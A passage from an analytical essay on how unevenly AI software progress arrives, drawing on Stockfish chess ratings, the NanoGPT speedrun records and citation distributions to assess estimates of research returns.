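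These numbers measure more than software progress. A model can set a record because its developers used more compute, better data or a better method, and the index doesn't distinguish between them. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. At that rate, compute accounts for 56% of the combined log growth if software efficiency grows threefold a year, and 38% if it grows tenfold. Steady growth in compute budgets therefore makes the index look more even than the software progress behind it.

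When companies release models more often, the same progress appears in the index as more and smaller steps. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median of about seven weeks for the models that have held the lead.

Suppose o1-preview and o1 each supplied 6 points. The effective number would be 6 if developers had delivered the other 23.5 points in four equal releases, and about 17 if they had released every tiny improvement separately. The amount discovered and the timing of the discoveries would be the same in both cases.

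Starting the series with GPT-4 also makes the record look more even, because it leaves out the advance that GPT-4 made. GPT-4 kept its lead longer than any later model, which suggests that this advance was large. Some of the small steps may not be real improvements, because a model is more likely to count as a record if measurement error happens to raise its score.

### Faster progress or a single step?

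Epoch AI reports that the frontier of the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The data go back to December 2021, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI found a similar pattern in that measure, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

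A single step could produce almost the same result. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year from December 2021 to December 2025, apart from one 12-point step at the end of October 2024, midway between the releases of o1-preview and o1. An analyst with evenly spaced observations fits two straight lines that meet at the date that gives the best fit.

The lines meet at the start of April 2024, seven months before the step, and the slope rises there from 8 points a year to 17. Because the connected lines can't jump at the step, the best fit steepens before it. The typical error is only about 2 points, which an analyst could easily mistake for ordinary noise. With the data available at the end of 2025, an estimated acceleration in April 2024 was therefore weak evidence that the underlying pace had changed.

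Later records provide a better test. If the only change had been one step, the index should have resumed rising by about 8 points a year after o1. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro is about 19 points above o1 and was released at most about a year and a half later. That is at least 12 points a year, without counting the o1 steps. The evidence now favours a step followed by faster growth, although the period since o1 is short and the estimate depends on a few models.

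Reasoning training may have produced both the step and the faster growth after it, as developers continued to improve and scale it up. Larger budgets for post-training could also explain the faster growth, as could many new innovations. The index can't separate these explanations because it measures only the performance of the finished model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some further evidence by comparing different kinds of tasks. It examined four measures and found acceleration in three, which concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these areas, which suit the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models because computers can check the answers.

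On the fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. One would expect this pattern if the acceleration came mainly from reasoning training and not from faster progress across all AI research. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

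## The Stockfish chess engine: a dense record with one large jump

Computer chess offers a cleaner record than released AI models do, because old and new versions of an engine can play each other on identical hardware. Any difference in strength then comes from software. Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish, a free open-source engine, to estimate r with a model that allows for jumps. The Stockfish record measures the efficiency of running a program, which is the efficiency that matters in the simple model of automated research.

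### Elo ratings, tests per day and the switch to a neural network

Chess players and engines have Elo ratings, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. Erdil and colleagues convert a lead of ΔE points into a factor of software efficiency:

factor = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

A doubling of efficiency is therefore worth 99 points. The series starts in 2013 and has 255 dated observations, about two a month, or 258 counting three days on which the developers measured several versions.

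For research input, they count the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's distributed testing platform. According to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*, a typical test consists of tens of thousands of games between a modified program and a reference version, and developers adopt a change only if the result is statistically significant. The count doesn't reflect how many people worked on the tests or how large each test was.

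A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Stockfish long scored them with rules that experts had written by hand. On August 6, 2020, its developers added NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" trained on evaluations of millions of positions. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the network runs fast on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports a gain of 93 points over the handwritten rules in 60,000 games, with an error of about 2 points, which is a 1.9-fold gain by the formula. The average step between observations in the record is about 3 points.

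Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, gained more than that. Chess.com's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives the figure in its title, and Stockfish's developers credit both the network and the associated tuning of the rest of the engine. *Useful data*, a page from the project's wiki, has results from a tournament of very fast games between nine releases. The gains over the previous release depend somewhat on which collection of opening positions the games start from:

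| Release | Elo gain, "UHO" openings | Elo gain, "8moves" openings |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 96 | 87 |
| Stockfish 9 | 47 | 40 |
| Stockfish 10 | 57 | 56 |
| Stockfish 11 | 32 | 24 |
| Stockfish 12 | 174 | 174 |
| Stockfish 13 | 71 | 65 |
| Stockfish 14 | 77 | 67 |
| Stockfish 15 | 74 | 42 |

Elo points are proportional to log increments under the formula, so the effective number of steps can be calculated directly from them. It is 6.3 with the first set of openings and 5.7 with the second, out of a possible 8. The step to Stockfish 12 is by far the largest but accounts for only about 30% of the total. The record is much more even than the experimental division of language-model progress, which has an effective number of 1.8.

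### From normal noise to a skewed stable process

The model starts from the exact solution of the Jones law. Let S be the sum of I^λ over the time between two observations. Then

(A₂^β − A₁^β) / β = θ · S

S is the time elapsed on the research clock described earlier, and the clock's speed here depends on the number of tests. In this version progress is pure drift, so the same S always produces the same rise in A^β.

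Adding normally distributed noise to the drift allows for ordinary ups and downs. Over twice the time, the drift doubles and the typical size of the noise grows by a factor of √2. But normal noise fits Stockfish's record badly. It makes a step thirty times the average practically impossible unless the noise is large everywhere, which is inconsistent with the quiet years. It is also symmetric, so the average gain must equal the median gain, whereas Stockfish's many small gains and rare large one put the average well above the median.

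Erdil and colleagues therefore turn to Lévy processes, random processes that can jump and whose increments over separate time intervals are independent. Because this class is very broad, they narrow it to stable processes, whose increments follow the stable laws described earlier. The same few parameters then cover a gap of one week or two months. Stable processes include the normal case at α = 2, so the data can be used to determine whether heavy tails are needed. They also set skewness to its maximum, which makes every jump a gain but still allows small declines.

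The fitted equation is approximately

(A₂^β − A₁^β) / β = μ·S + c · A₁^(β − β/α) · S^(1/α) · Y

where μ is the drift, c the size of the noise and Y a standard skewed stable variable with tail index α. The factor containing A₁ makes noise and drift respond consistently to diminishing returns. When a higher A slows relative progress, it does so as if the clock had slowed, for jumps as well as for drift.

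Theory also allows other noise structures. One drops the factor with A₁. Another assumes that all research done at the same moment shares the same luck, instead of each unit of input having its own. Erdil and colleagues note that the choice of structure substantially changes estimates of λ, β and r in practice. For Stockfish they report results for only one structure, so the published standard errors don't include this uncertainty.

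### A fitted value of 0.825 against a naive 2.4

The best fit has β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, with standard errors of 0.066 and 0.079. That makes r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 and a usual 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. The naive method gives nearly three times as much. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests per day by 23%, and 0.55/0.23 is 2.4. (If these are ordinary percentages and not logarithmic rates, the ratio of log growth rates is 2.1.)

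The jump explains little of this gap. Removing a gain of 93 to 130 points from about a decade of progress lowers the naive estimate only to about 2.0 or 2.1. Most of the gap comes from a slowdown. At the average growth rates and the fitted exponents, the growth rate of A should itself change by

0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 = −0.17

a year in logs. In the fitted model, Stockfish's early progress was far above what its research effort could sustain, and if tests keep growing by 23% a year, efficiency growth eventually settles at 0.825 × 23%, or 19%. The naive method assumes that growth has already settled. So the case for 0.825 depends on whether the slowdown is real.

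To check whether the number of tests matters at all, Erdil and colleagues also compared the model with one in which λ = 0, so that progress continues at the same pace however much testing developers do. A likelihood ratio test rejects λ = 0 (p = 0.004). They then fitted both models to the first 80% of the observations and scored them on the remaining 20%. The model with a free λ scored 2.79 nats higher, so the held-out data were about 16 times as probable under it. That advantage is slight for about 51 observations, and they describe the evidence as weaker than they would like.

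### What a quiet period reveals about the tail

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that discontinuities like the one in 2020 were rather uncommon when they simulated the fitted process, and that they deliberately chose the 80% split to include the jump in the training data. With an earlier split, the fitted α was close to 2 in both models, and the comparison depended on which model happened to have the smaller α and could better accommodate the jump.

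A calculation with skewed stable laws shows why. The table measures jumps in units of the scale parameter c, which for normal noise is the standard deviation divided by √2. The middle column gives the chance that 204 observations, 80% of the record's length, contain no jump above 10 units. The last column shows how much one jump of 30 units lowers the log-likelihood, compared with a step of the most likely size.

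| Tail index α | No jump in 204 observations | Nats lost on one large jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | nearly 100% | 225 |
| 1.99 | 98% | 13 |
| 1.9 | 77% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 8 |

A record of this length without a jump is good evidence against α = 1.5, but it hardly distinguishes 1.9 from 2. If a jump then occurs, however, the difference between 1.99 and 2 changes the score by more than 200 nats, whereas including research input improved it by 2.79. A test on the later data would therefore have measured a tiny difference between two estimates of α and shown almost nothing about λ. The later split avoids that problem, but its held-out data contain no comparable jump, so it can't test whether the model predicts jumps.

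Jumps are rare in the simulations. With α = 1.9, a jump above 10 units occurs once in about 780 observations, or roughly once in thirty years at Stockfish's rate of measurement. The project may have been lucky to get one in a decade, or the fitted tail may be too thin. A stable process uses the same α for ordinary fluctuations and for jumps, and over 250 ordinary observations influence the fitted α more than one extraordinary observation does.

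Some of those ordinary fluctuations may be measurement error rather than progress. A match of 60,000 games has an error of about 2 points, and the average step is only about 3 points. With so many games, the errors are close to normally distributed, so they would push α towards 2 and make the noise look larger than it is. They also violate the assumption that steps are independent, because a version that scores too high by luck makes one step look too large and the next too small.

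A model with a jump component, like the compound Poisson model used earlier, would model jumps separately from everyday noise, but it would have to estimate their frequency and size from one event. In July 2020, the record contained no jump of this kind, and choosing a different distribution could not have made up for the missing data.

### How precise is the estimate?

The standard errors come from refitting the model to 100 bootstrap samples. Analysts usually create such samples by drawing observations at random from the record, with replacement. Under that procedure, the interval containing the NNUE jump would be missing from 37% of samples, appear once in 37%, and appear twice or more in the rest. The refits would measure how the estimate changes with the weight of this one jump, but not how it would change with jumps of other sizes or at other dates.

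The two tests of λ also give different results. The estimate of 0.392 is 5.0 bootstrap standard errors above zero, which would normally mean a p-value below one in a million. But the likelihood ratio test gives p = 0.004, which corresponds to only 2.9 standard errors. In the US productivity data, the two methods nearly agree, at 1.6 and 1.5 standard errors. For Stockfish, the likelihood may have an unusual shape, or the bootstrap errors may be too small by a factor of about 1.7. If the standard error of r were too small by the same factor, the corrected interval for r would run from about 0.3 to 1.3.

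The conversion from Elo matters even more, and the standard error does not account for it. The constant 142.987, which a major Stockfish contributor recommended, matches a rule in *Useful data* that a 1% speedup gains 1.43 Elo points in games with 60 seconds per player plus a small increment per move. In 10-second games, the same speedup gains 2.10 points. *Useful data* recommends the linear rule only for speedups below about 5%.

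Changing the constant rescales every log increment by the same factor. This changes the fitted β but not λ, so r is inversely proportional to the constant. The slope from the short games gives a constant of 210, which lowers r to 0.56. In the longer games, a copy of Stockfish with eight times as much time as another gained 218 points, or 105 per unit of log efficiency. Using the constant from this larger speedup raises r to 1.13. Reasonable conversions from one wiki page therefore put r on either side of 1.

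*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* argues that testing Stockfish against its own older versions inflates its Elo gains. This bias may partly cancel out, because the conversion applied to those gains also comes from matches between copies of Stockfish.

Later matches suggest that no single constant can convert rating points into efficiency gains. Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 points in the longer games, which the formula converts into a 3.1-fold gain. But Stockfish 14 still lost with eight times as much time, and according to the wiki it needs about 16 times as much to play equally well. With a more balanced set of openings, Stockfish 17 led by only 72 points, a 1.6-fold gain by the formula. In the short games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17, so this progress is scale-dependent.

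If Elo differences understate recent gains more than earlier ones, part of the slowdown is an artefact of the conversion, and the estimated β is too high and r too low. A better series would measure how much extra time each old version needs to match its successor at a fixed, realistic time limit.

Epoch AI treats the Stockfish result as weak evidence against runaway progress, if AI research resembles chess programming. It gives the result more weight than its estimates for four other software fields because the chess data are the best. The frequency of the data justifies some preference, but having 255 dated ratings doesn't reduce a conversion error that applies to all of them.

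### Tests that follow promising ideas, and progress from elsewhere

The number of tests, like other measures of research input, may respond to how promising the work looks. Developers submit a test when they have an idea worth trying, so a good new method can raise the count before it raises the rating. In that case, doubling the testing capacity would bring less improvement than λ suggests, and the p-value of 0.004 doesn't rule this out.

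NNUE also shows that a project's own effort can be the wrong input to measure. Programmers first developed the method for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and others ported it to Stockfish. Fishtest recorded the tests needed to adopt it but none of the work that produced it. If the 2020 jump had little to do with Stockfish's testing, it is sensible to treat it as luck when estimating λ, but less so when estimating the returns to research as a whole, since the jump did come from someone's research.

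The borrowing continued with later networks, which developers trained on data from Leela Chess Zero, another open-source engine, according to Stockfish's notes for version 16. Stockfish's developers say they trained Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. The count of tests also leaves out the computing power used for those evaluations.

Erdil and colleagues use chess to illustrate this choice between a narrow and a broad measure. One could count people working on leading chess engines, or researchers working on game-playing programs worldwide. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a low base. If the broad count grew half as fast as the narrow one, using it would double the naive estimate of r.

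### Faster progress after the jump

No later release has matched the jump in the official figures available. Stockfish's developers put version 13 at least 35 points above version 12, and they report gains of up to 50 points for version 16 over its predecessor and up to 46 for version 17. Stockfish 11, the last release before NNUE, had gained 50.

Progress per year differs from progress per release, because releases came more often for a while. In the wiki's tournament, Stockfish gained 207 to 242 points, depending on the openings, in the four years from version 7 to version 11. After the jump, it gained 174 to 222 points in the twenty months from version 12 to version 15, which is about twice as fast.

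The fitted model instead predicts that, with β = 0.476, a 1.9-fold rise in A lowers later growth by 26% if testing stays the same. To double the growth rate despite this slowdown, tests per day would have had to rise about thirteenfold, more than they grew over the whole decade at the average rate. The exact factor is uncertain because the tournament games are much faster than those used to fit the conversion, but the gap is large.

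A plausible reason is that NNUE gave developers a new part of the engine to improve. Version 13 already had a network retrained on billions of positions and much faster code for running it. In a Lévy process, a jump affects the chance or size of later gains only through A, and here that effect reduces relative growth. To represent an innovation that makes others easier to find, a model must let one jump raise the later rate of progress, and Stockfish provides only one example for estimating the size of that increase.

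## The NanoGPT speedrun: a public log of every improvement

Stockfish's record is dense, but one rating can reflect several changes. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, comes closer to one entry per improvement. Contestants train on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips until the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Record 1 is a 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which reached that loss in 45 minutes. According to the contest's page, copied in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, entrants may change almost anything except the stream of text, but they must run their program often enough to show that its average loss meets the target.

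Nearly every record comes with a program or a log of the run, so other people can repeat most steps. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) uses these records to test AI agents. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the previous record's program and tries to reproduce the next improvement.

In an April 2026 note, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that time the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR's second analysis, from July 2026, counted 82 records up to April. In May, three students submitted a program that cut the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2 (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). In June, Wang (2026) reported that AI-driven work by a group called Recursive had lowered it from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, which would make the total speedup 35-fold.

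### Five records supply nearly half of the gain

The 77 records contain 76 improvements with a total log increment of 3.45. The first three improvements contributed 0.36, 0.23 and 0.11. These were the five largest:

| Record | Date | Time in minutes | Log increment | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 | 0.38 | New activation function, normalisation inside attention, new starting values, padded embeddings |
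| 2 | June 2024 | 45 to 31.4 | 0.36 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| 12 | November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.03 | 0.36 | FlexAttention |
| 9 | November 2024 | 10.8 to 8.2 | 0.28 | Extra connections that skip layers, momentum warm-up, a limit on output values |
| 3 | October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 | 0.23 | Muon optimiser |

Together, the five make up 47% of the log gain, and all of them came in the first six months. Muon, the best known, takes the change that an ordinary optimiser would make to a matrix of parameters and adjusts it to be about equally strong in every direction. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. FlexAttention, a software tool that efficiently computes restricted patterns of attention, let the model train on sequences of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024.

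Later steps were much smaller, and METR reports that no record after the 19th cut the time by more than 8%. Given that limit, the effective number of innovations for the whole series must be between 17 and 19, however the later gains were divided. The effective number was about 6 for Stockfish's releases and 1.8 for the experimental division of language-model progress. Under the earlier rule of thumb, an effective number of 18 gives the total log gain a relative standard error of about 24%.

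### The effect of bundling and splitting

However, a contestant with four ideas can submit them together or one at a time, so the records are not natural units of innovation. Record 5 contained at least four changes, while Muon was introduced in one record, improved in another and had its calculations spread across the chips in a third. Merging those three records gives a log increment of 0.49, the largest in the series.

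| How the gains are divided | Effective number |
|---|---|
| One step per record | 17 to 19 |
| The three Muon records merged | 14 to 15 |
| Records 2, 5 and 9 split equally among their listed changes | 25 to 28 |
| One step per calendar month | about 5.5 |

The monthly figure is so low because progress came in a burst. Between October 4 and November 19, 2024, the record fell from 31.4 to 5.03 minutes. Those seven weeks account for 53% of the log gain over 22 months. The rule of thumb for standard errors assumes that innovations arrive independently. This burst suggests that they did not, so the 24% is probably too low.

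A second track of the contest shows how many improvements a single record can bundle together. It uses a larger model, with 350 million parameters, and a lower target loss of 2.92. The baseline took 5.8 hours. The second record, set in January 2025, used the methods contestants had developed on the small track and took 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold gain in one step. The effective number is 1.1 over this track's first eight records, compared with about 12 for the small-track records that built up the same methods.

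Contestants also split one idea over several records and combine parts of different ideas in a single record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, with rough estimates of the seconds each saved. Varying how far back attention reaches during training took four submissions. One of those four also included a faster attention library and part of a change to how training sequences line up with documents. The 16 changes have an effective number of 11 when counted by idea, which means the savings are spread fairly evenly. The small size of the later records therefore isn't just a result of splitting large ideas.

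### When did the steps get smaller?

An informal statistical test, posted as a forum comment, found the clearest change of pace at record 12. This kind of test tries every possible break, fits a separate line to the times on each side, and picks the break that improves the fit most. With time and record number both on logarithmic scales, the line is steeper before record 12 than after.

The test is weak evidence of a change in how research works. Record 12 is one of the three largest steps, and every later time includes its gain, so a test on the recorded times tends to find a break there even if the underlying pace didn't change. The increments themselves fell more gradually. The average log increment per record was 0.20 up to record 12, 0.07 from there to record 19, and 0.014 from then until March 2026. METR places the bend at record 19 instead of record 12.

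Record numbers also don't measure calendar time or effort. Contestants set no new record for almost four months after January 2025, and the two records set in May cut training time by only about 1% in total. Training time then halved over the next ten months, a pace equivalent to a 2.4-fold gain per year. A plot by date therefore shows a burst, a pause and a recovery, while a plot by record number looks like a slow decline.

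### Most of the gain came from existing ideas

The origins of the ideas help explain the early pace. In METR's April note, the researcher used an AI model, Claude, to grade each record by where its main idea came from and how non-obvious it was. "Imported" records apply a known technique directly, "adapted" ones modify a known technique significantly, and "invented" ones introduce an idea that originated in the contest.

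| Origin | Combined speedup | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 | 14% |

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records and supplied about half of the log gain from all inventions. A third of the later records were inventions, but their gains were small. So the large early gains mostly measure how quickly a small project could catch up with published research, and they give little evidence of how often researchers make large discoveries.

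Grading the contributions by depth gives a similar result. Shallow and moderate contributions together multiplied speed 21-fold, accounting for about 89% of the log gain. One shallow contribution was upgrading to a new version of PyTorch, the standard software library for such work, which alone cut the time by 8%. METR also counts the switch to FlexAttention, one of the largest steps, as relatively shallow because other people had already done the difficult work of writing the tool. Muon, METR's example of a breakthrough, accounted for 7% of the total.

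In this log, the size of a step is a poor guide to the depth of the idea behind it. The grades are one researcher's judgement, made with AI help, and a contest with a fixed target may reward depth less than research in general does. Part of Muon's value also comes from its use elsewhere, which the contest doesn't measure.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human. *Aster* (2026), a paper about one of these systems, reports cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by using the chips' memory more efficiently, and gives gains of 1.3% and 0.9% for two others. Gains of this size are typical of late records. METR found no deep idea among the four, but points out that a random sample of four recent human records could easily contain none either.

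### What another 1% costs

METR's July analysis estimates the labor cost of improving the speedrun. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussion. The model's estimates for those six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement since record 19, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

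Before record 19, a 1% gain cost only about $200. METR attributes the lower cost to imported ideas, which other people had paid to develop. An invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as an imported one.

Since record 19, the price of a given percentage improvement has hardly changed, even though software efficiency has roughly doubled. In the Jones law, that implies a β near 0, which would put r far above 1. METR doubts that the price would stay the same over a wider range, and including the early records reverses the result. By METR's figures, about $50,000 of labour went into the records before 19, when efficiency rose 14-fold, and about $200,000 into those after it, when efficiency rose 2.3-fold. With λ set to 1, the exact solution of the Jones law gives a β of about 1.9 and an r of about 0.5.

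Neither figure is a reliable estimate of r. The first depends on noisy estimates of effort over a single doubling. If β were 0.5, the effort needed for a 1% gain would have risen by 41% over that doubling, and a model that infers effort from finished code could easily miss this increase. For record 46, the model's estimate was about 7 hours, but the contributor remembered spending 40. The second figure exaggerates the slowdown because it leaves out the effort behind ideas from outside the contest.

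Failed ideas account for much of the effort. One of the two contributors tried about 30 ideas over three days before finding the one behind record 58. That contributor also reported some 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, equal to nearly a third of METR's 1,650-hour estimate for all contestants together, which excludes them. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, students tested a couple of dozen changes, most of which made training worse, and ended with a gain of 0.7%. Leaving out failures hardly affects the effective number, since a failed idea adds nothing to software efficiency, but it makes research look more productive than it is.

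METR also ran AI agents on the task, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 per run. The two best agents achieved gains of about 1.5% and 1% that held up when METR repeated the measurements. At METR's price for human labour, the same gains would have cost $2,500 to $3,750.

### Hardware, tuning and timing

The contest measures time, so a gain can come from using the chips better without saving any computation. Such gains seem to be a minority. By early 2025, training took 15 times less time than the baseline and used 14 times fewer tokens (0.73 billion instead of 10 billion), so time per token had fallen by only about 9%. Faster code may have contributed more than that, because it offset additions to the model that slowed each step. In the list of 16 changes from 2025, engineering accounts for about a third of the seconds saved.

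Some of the gains also carry over to other hardware. *TrainBridge* (2026) gives training times for records 39 to 50 on graphics chips and on neural processing units, a different type of AI chip. Between records 39 and 50, training time fell by 13% on the graphics chips and by 11% on the neural processing units, before any tuning for the latter.

Tuning to the target is harder to separate out. The baseline's code was already fast, but its training recipe stayed close to GPT-2's, and one of the first changes was a better learning rate. Late records often depend on settings that suit this particular model and target loss. The contest's maintainer reviewed the AI agents' changes for METR and judged that most of them adjusted settings in ways that would be little use for other models.

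Measurement problems matter most for small improvements. New timing rules and a newer version of PyTorch raised record 21's time from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes, a larger change than the next two records achieved together. The same program can also run at different speeds on nominally identical machines. The students' baseline had an official time of about 81.8 seconds but took 85.9 on the H100s they rented. The maintainers therefore run the new and old programs on the same machine and subtract the difference from the official record. This removes most of the hardware effect, but any lucky measurement they accept stays in the total.

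### A contest at one scale

Every record on the main track trains a model of about the same size to the same loss, so the records don't show whether an innovation's gain grows with compute. The few tests on larger models suggest that most of the gains carry over, though somewhat reduced. The 12-fold step on the 350-million-parameter track came when the small track had reached a 15-fold gain. In another test, contestants scaled the October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on sentence completion for $233. The baseline cost $576, so the gain was 2.5-fold, when the small track had reached about 3.5-fold. In Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, the maintainer accepts that some methods, such as the limit on output values, are unlikely to work at scale.

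Some ideas that fail in the contest might also do better in longer runs. The students tried several optimisers that average over many past steps, and all of them failed. They think the run is too short, because these methods need more than about 1,500 steps to become effective and a record run now has fewer. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them should have saved about three seconds, but recompiling the program at each change of length took longer than that. In a training run of several weeks, that delay would hardly matter.

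### Many small steps after one large one

The speedrun started with a transformer and a well-chosen body of text, seven years after the transformer was introduced, so its many modest improvements don't contradict the finding that the transformer dominates the longer record. They correspond to the "everything else" row of the experimental breakdown, where Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 2.6.

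The speedrun gained 31-fold in under two years, while the experiments put those other improvements at 2.6-fold. Part of the difference comes from the speedrun baseline's untuned training recipe and from methods that suit only small models. But the experiments tested only a handful of components, and Muon appeared after the period they cover, so 2.6 may well be too low.

Replacing the 2.6 with every actual step of the speedrun gives a high-end guess at how much this could matter. The effective number for language-model progress then rises from 1.8 to 3.1, or to 4.7 if the transformer was only a 32-fold improvement, the midpoint of the estimates by Sanderson and colleagues. Either way, dozens of documented improvements add only one to three to the effective number, because the transformer's gain was so much larger than any of theirs.

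The choice of starting date matters even without the transformer. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a GPT-2-level model on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019. The speedrun covers a factor of 31, which leaves a 23-fold gain from the years before it began. No comparable log exists for those years, so the effective number since 2019 could be anywhere from about 4, if that gain came in one step, to above 60, if it came in very many tiny steps.

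## Are innovations in AI more uneven than in other fields?

The effective number of innovations is about 1.8 for the experimental division of language-model progress and about 18 for the speedrun. Neither figure shows whether AI is unusual, because other fields also have a few famous breakthroughs among many minor improvements. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks AI is ordinary in this respect. In a 2018 blog post, he proposed a test based on citations.

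### Hanson's argument and his test

Hanson asks whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. That would be more likely if AI progress came in unusually large lumps, because a single team might find one. He reads the research on innovation as showing that most of the value usually lies in many small improvements, and he expects the same of AI.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had offered a counterexample, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that discarded human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one such gain should hardly change estimates of how large AI advances usually are, just as one big earthquake hardly changes the estimated distribution of earthquakes. He accepted that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

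The comparison works for earthquakes because seismologists have recorded thousands of them. In a short record, like the ten-year examples earlier, a single jump matters a lot. Hanson could answer that other fields have the long record that AI lacks, but that helps only if AI resembles those fields.

Robin Hanson's test assumes that larger advances attract more citations. If progress in machine learning were more uneven than in other fields, its citations should be more concentrated on a few papers. Hanson quoted a paper in *Science* reporting that citations follow the same curve in most disciplines, and he predicted that recent machine learning would show much the same pattern. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he added that citations are "not that lumpy" in any field, because the most cited papers receive a relatively small share of them.

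### What the citation data show

The common curve comes from *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. In all 14 fields studied, the results roughly followed a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a variance of 1.3.

That curve is already very uneven. It implies that the top tenth of papers receive 44% of all citations, a share that is hard to call relatively small. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (2016) quotes almost the same figure from a large survey, in which 9% to 10% of articles accounted for about 44% of citations.

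The curve is also based on very little computing research, since the only computing field among the 14 was cybernetics, with 704 journal papers. Radicchi and colleagues also left out uncited papers. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the exercise for 184 fields and included them. If the curve were universal, the share of papers in the global top tenth should have been more than 10% above or below its expected value in about 13 fields, but it was in 55. When they excluded uncited papers, this happened in 23 of 176 fields, against an expected 14, so the curve describes cited papers fairly well.

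Computer science seems to be one of the exceptions. In *The skewness of computer science*, Franceschet (2009) counted ten years of citations to about 9,000 journal papers and 9,000 conference papers from 1999. He measured how concentrated the citations were with the Gini index, which is 0 when all papers have equal citations and 1 when one paper has them all.

| Papers | Uncited | Gini index, all papers | Gini index, cited papers only |
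|---|---|---|---|
| Common curve | left out | – | 0.58 |
| Computer science journals | 21% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Computer science conferences | 56% | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The last column is calculated from the others using the lognormal formula. Conference papers are the most relevant here because machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. One conference paper received 2,707 of the 38,837 citations. The formula used earlier for log increments gives an effective number of conference papers of about 140 with that paper and about 390 without it. Some of the extra concentration may come from mixing specialities with different citation habits, since Franceschet found less concentration within single journals and conferences.

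*Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski 2014) avoids that problem by using equally broad categories for every subject. It fits power laws to the most cited papers of 1998 to 2002 in 27 fields. Computer science had the heaviest tail, with a tail index of 1.78 in the definition used earlier. It was the only field with an index below 2, where a power law has infinite variance. Medicine came next at 2.07, and neuroscience had the thinnest tail at 3.69. However, a pure power law fits the computer science data badly, and distributions with thinner extreme tails fit better, so the low index doesn't mean the variance is actually infinite.

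These data predate the rise of neural networks. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) covers the next period, counting citations five years after publication. At CVPR, the main computer vision conference, the median poster paper of 2014 had 43 citations, and 23% of all papers had more than 100. The common curve with a median of 43 also predicts 23%. But the top paper had 10,000 citations, which the same curve predicts for only about one paper in a million. Citations at CVPR therefore mostly followed the same pattern as in other fields, except that the top paper had far more than the pattern predicts. In 2008, none of the seven conferences in the study had produced a paper with more than 1,000 citations in five years.

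Citation inequality has since changed in different directions. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) reports that the upper tail of citations at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, was exceptionally long between 2014 and 2017 and contracted after 2020. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) finds that across computer science, the Gini index of each year's citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then fell slightly. If citations were lognormally distributed at both points, the rise to 0.69 would roughly halve the effective number of papers.

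Trends like this depend on how researchers adjust for the growing number of papers. In *Publication boost in Web of Science journals* (2016), the tail of the computer science citation distribution became thinner over time without such an adjustment and heavier with it. Lu and colleagues also measure computing as a whole, and AI's share of computing papers grew from 40% to over 55% during the same years.

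A proper version of Hanson's test would compare machine learning with other fields in the same years, count citations over the same period, and include conference papers. The available evidence leans against his prediction, mainly because computing was already more uneven than most fields before deep learning began, but it gives much less support to the idea that recent machine learning is exceptional.

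### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

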